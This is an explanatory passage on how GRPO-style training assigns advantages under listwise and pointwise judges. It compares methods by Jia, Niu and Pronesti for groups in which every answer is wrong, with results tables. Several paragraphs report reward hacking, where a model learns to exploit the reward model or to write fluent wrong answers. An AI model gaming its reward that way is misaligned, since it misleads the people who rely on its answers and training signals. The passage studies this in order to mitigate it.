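Song and colleagues also object that listwise scores can shift when the set of candidates changes. This matters less in GRPO because advantages already depend on the group. An output that scores 8 has an advantage of 0 in a group scored 9, 8, 8, 7 and 0.47 in a group scored 9, 8, 8, 1. But a shift that reverses the order of two outputs can mislead training.

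### Rewarding the best of a bad group

If every output in a group is bad, a ranking still puts one of them first, and training makes that output more likely. Yang and colleagues list this as a limitation of judging translations together, but standardised pointwise scores have the same problem, since scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1 give the same advantages as 9, 8, 8 and 7. If a pointwise judge gives every bad output the same score, however, the advantages are zero, while a ranking without ties still produces large ones.

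Rewarding the best of a bad group can be useful, because a model that can't yet write a good answer may improve by writing more answers like its least bad ones. But it is harmful when the judge prefers a bad output for the wrong reason. For example, if every answer to a maths problem is wrong and the judge ranks the most fluent one first, the model learns to write fluent wrong answers.

One possible remedy is to subtract a fixed pass mark from each score instead of the group mean, so that every output in a bad group gets a negative advantage. But when Niu and colleagues tried fixed baselines on maths problems, accuracy dropped and training became less stable.

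A verifier, such as a program that checks answers, can limit the problem, but it depends on how the method uses it. Suppose four answers are all wrong and the judge or reward model ranks them without ties. The advantages, from first place to last, are as follows:

| Method | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jia and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
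| Niu and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.51 | −1.35 |
| Pronesti and colleagues | 2 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −2 |

Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking only correct answers, but the model then learns nothing from a group where every answer is wrong. Niu and colleagues cap a wrong answer's advantage at 0.001, so training discourages the worst wrong answers without encouraging the best ones. The figures in their row assume that the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. Their ranking bonus is at most 0.1 points, but when every answer in a group is wrong, this division scales the bonus up, so its small size no longer limits its effect.

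Pronesti and colleagues rank outputs by correctness first and then by the reward model's score. A wrong answer can never rank above a correct one, but if all the answers are wrong, the reward model alone determines the update, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

Their method still did best on maths, with an average accuracy of 42.1%, compared with 37.4% for answer checking and 39.5% for the best weighted sum. Each figure comes from a single run. They credit the result to ranking every correct answer above every wrong one, but the weighted sum with 80% on the answer check does that too. The 2.6-point lead must therefore have another cause, such as the even spacing of the ranks, larger updates or chance.

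Putting correct answers first also reduced the damage when the model learned to exploit the reward model. Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times as long as usual and compared their method with an equally weighted sum:

| Training reward | Length of training | Reward model's score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | Usual | 0.65 | 76.4% |
| Equally weighted sum | Three times as long | 0.91 | 74.8% |
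| Correctness first, then rank | Usual | 0.64 | 78.1% |
| Correctness first, then rank | Three times as long | 0.77 | 77.6% |

With both methods, the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell, but accuracy fell less when correctness came first. The drawback of putting correctness first is that if the verifier marks a correct answer as wrong, that answer ranks below every answer the verifier accepts, however high its score from the reward model.

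Essays and most chat answers have no such verifier. A developer could instead set a pass mark for pointwise scores and skip any group in which no output reaches it, though this also depends on the judge scoring accurately. Yang and colleagues leave combining absolute quality limits with relative rankings to future work.
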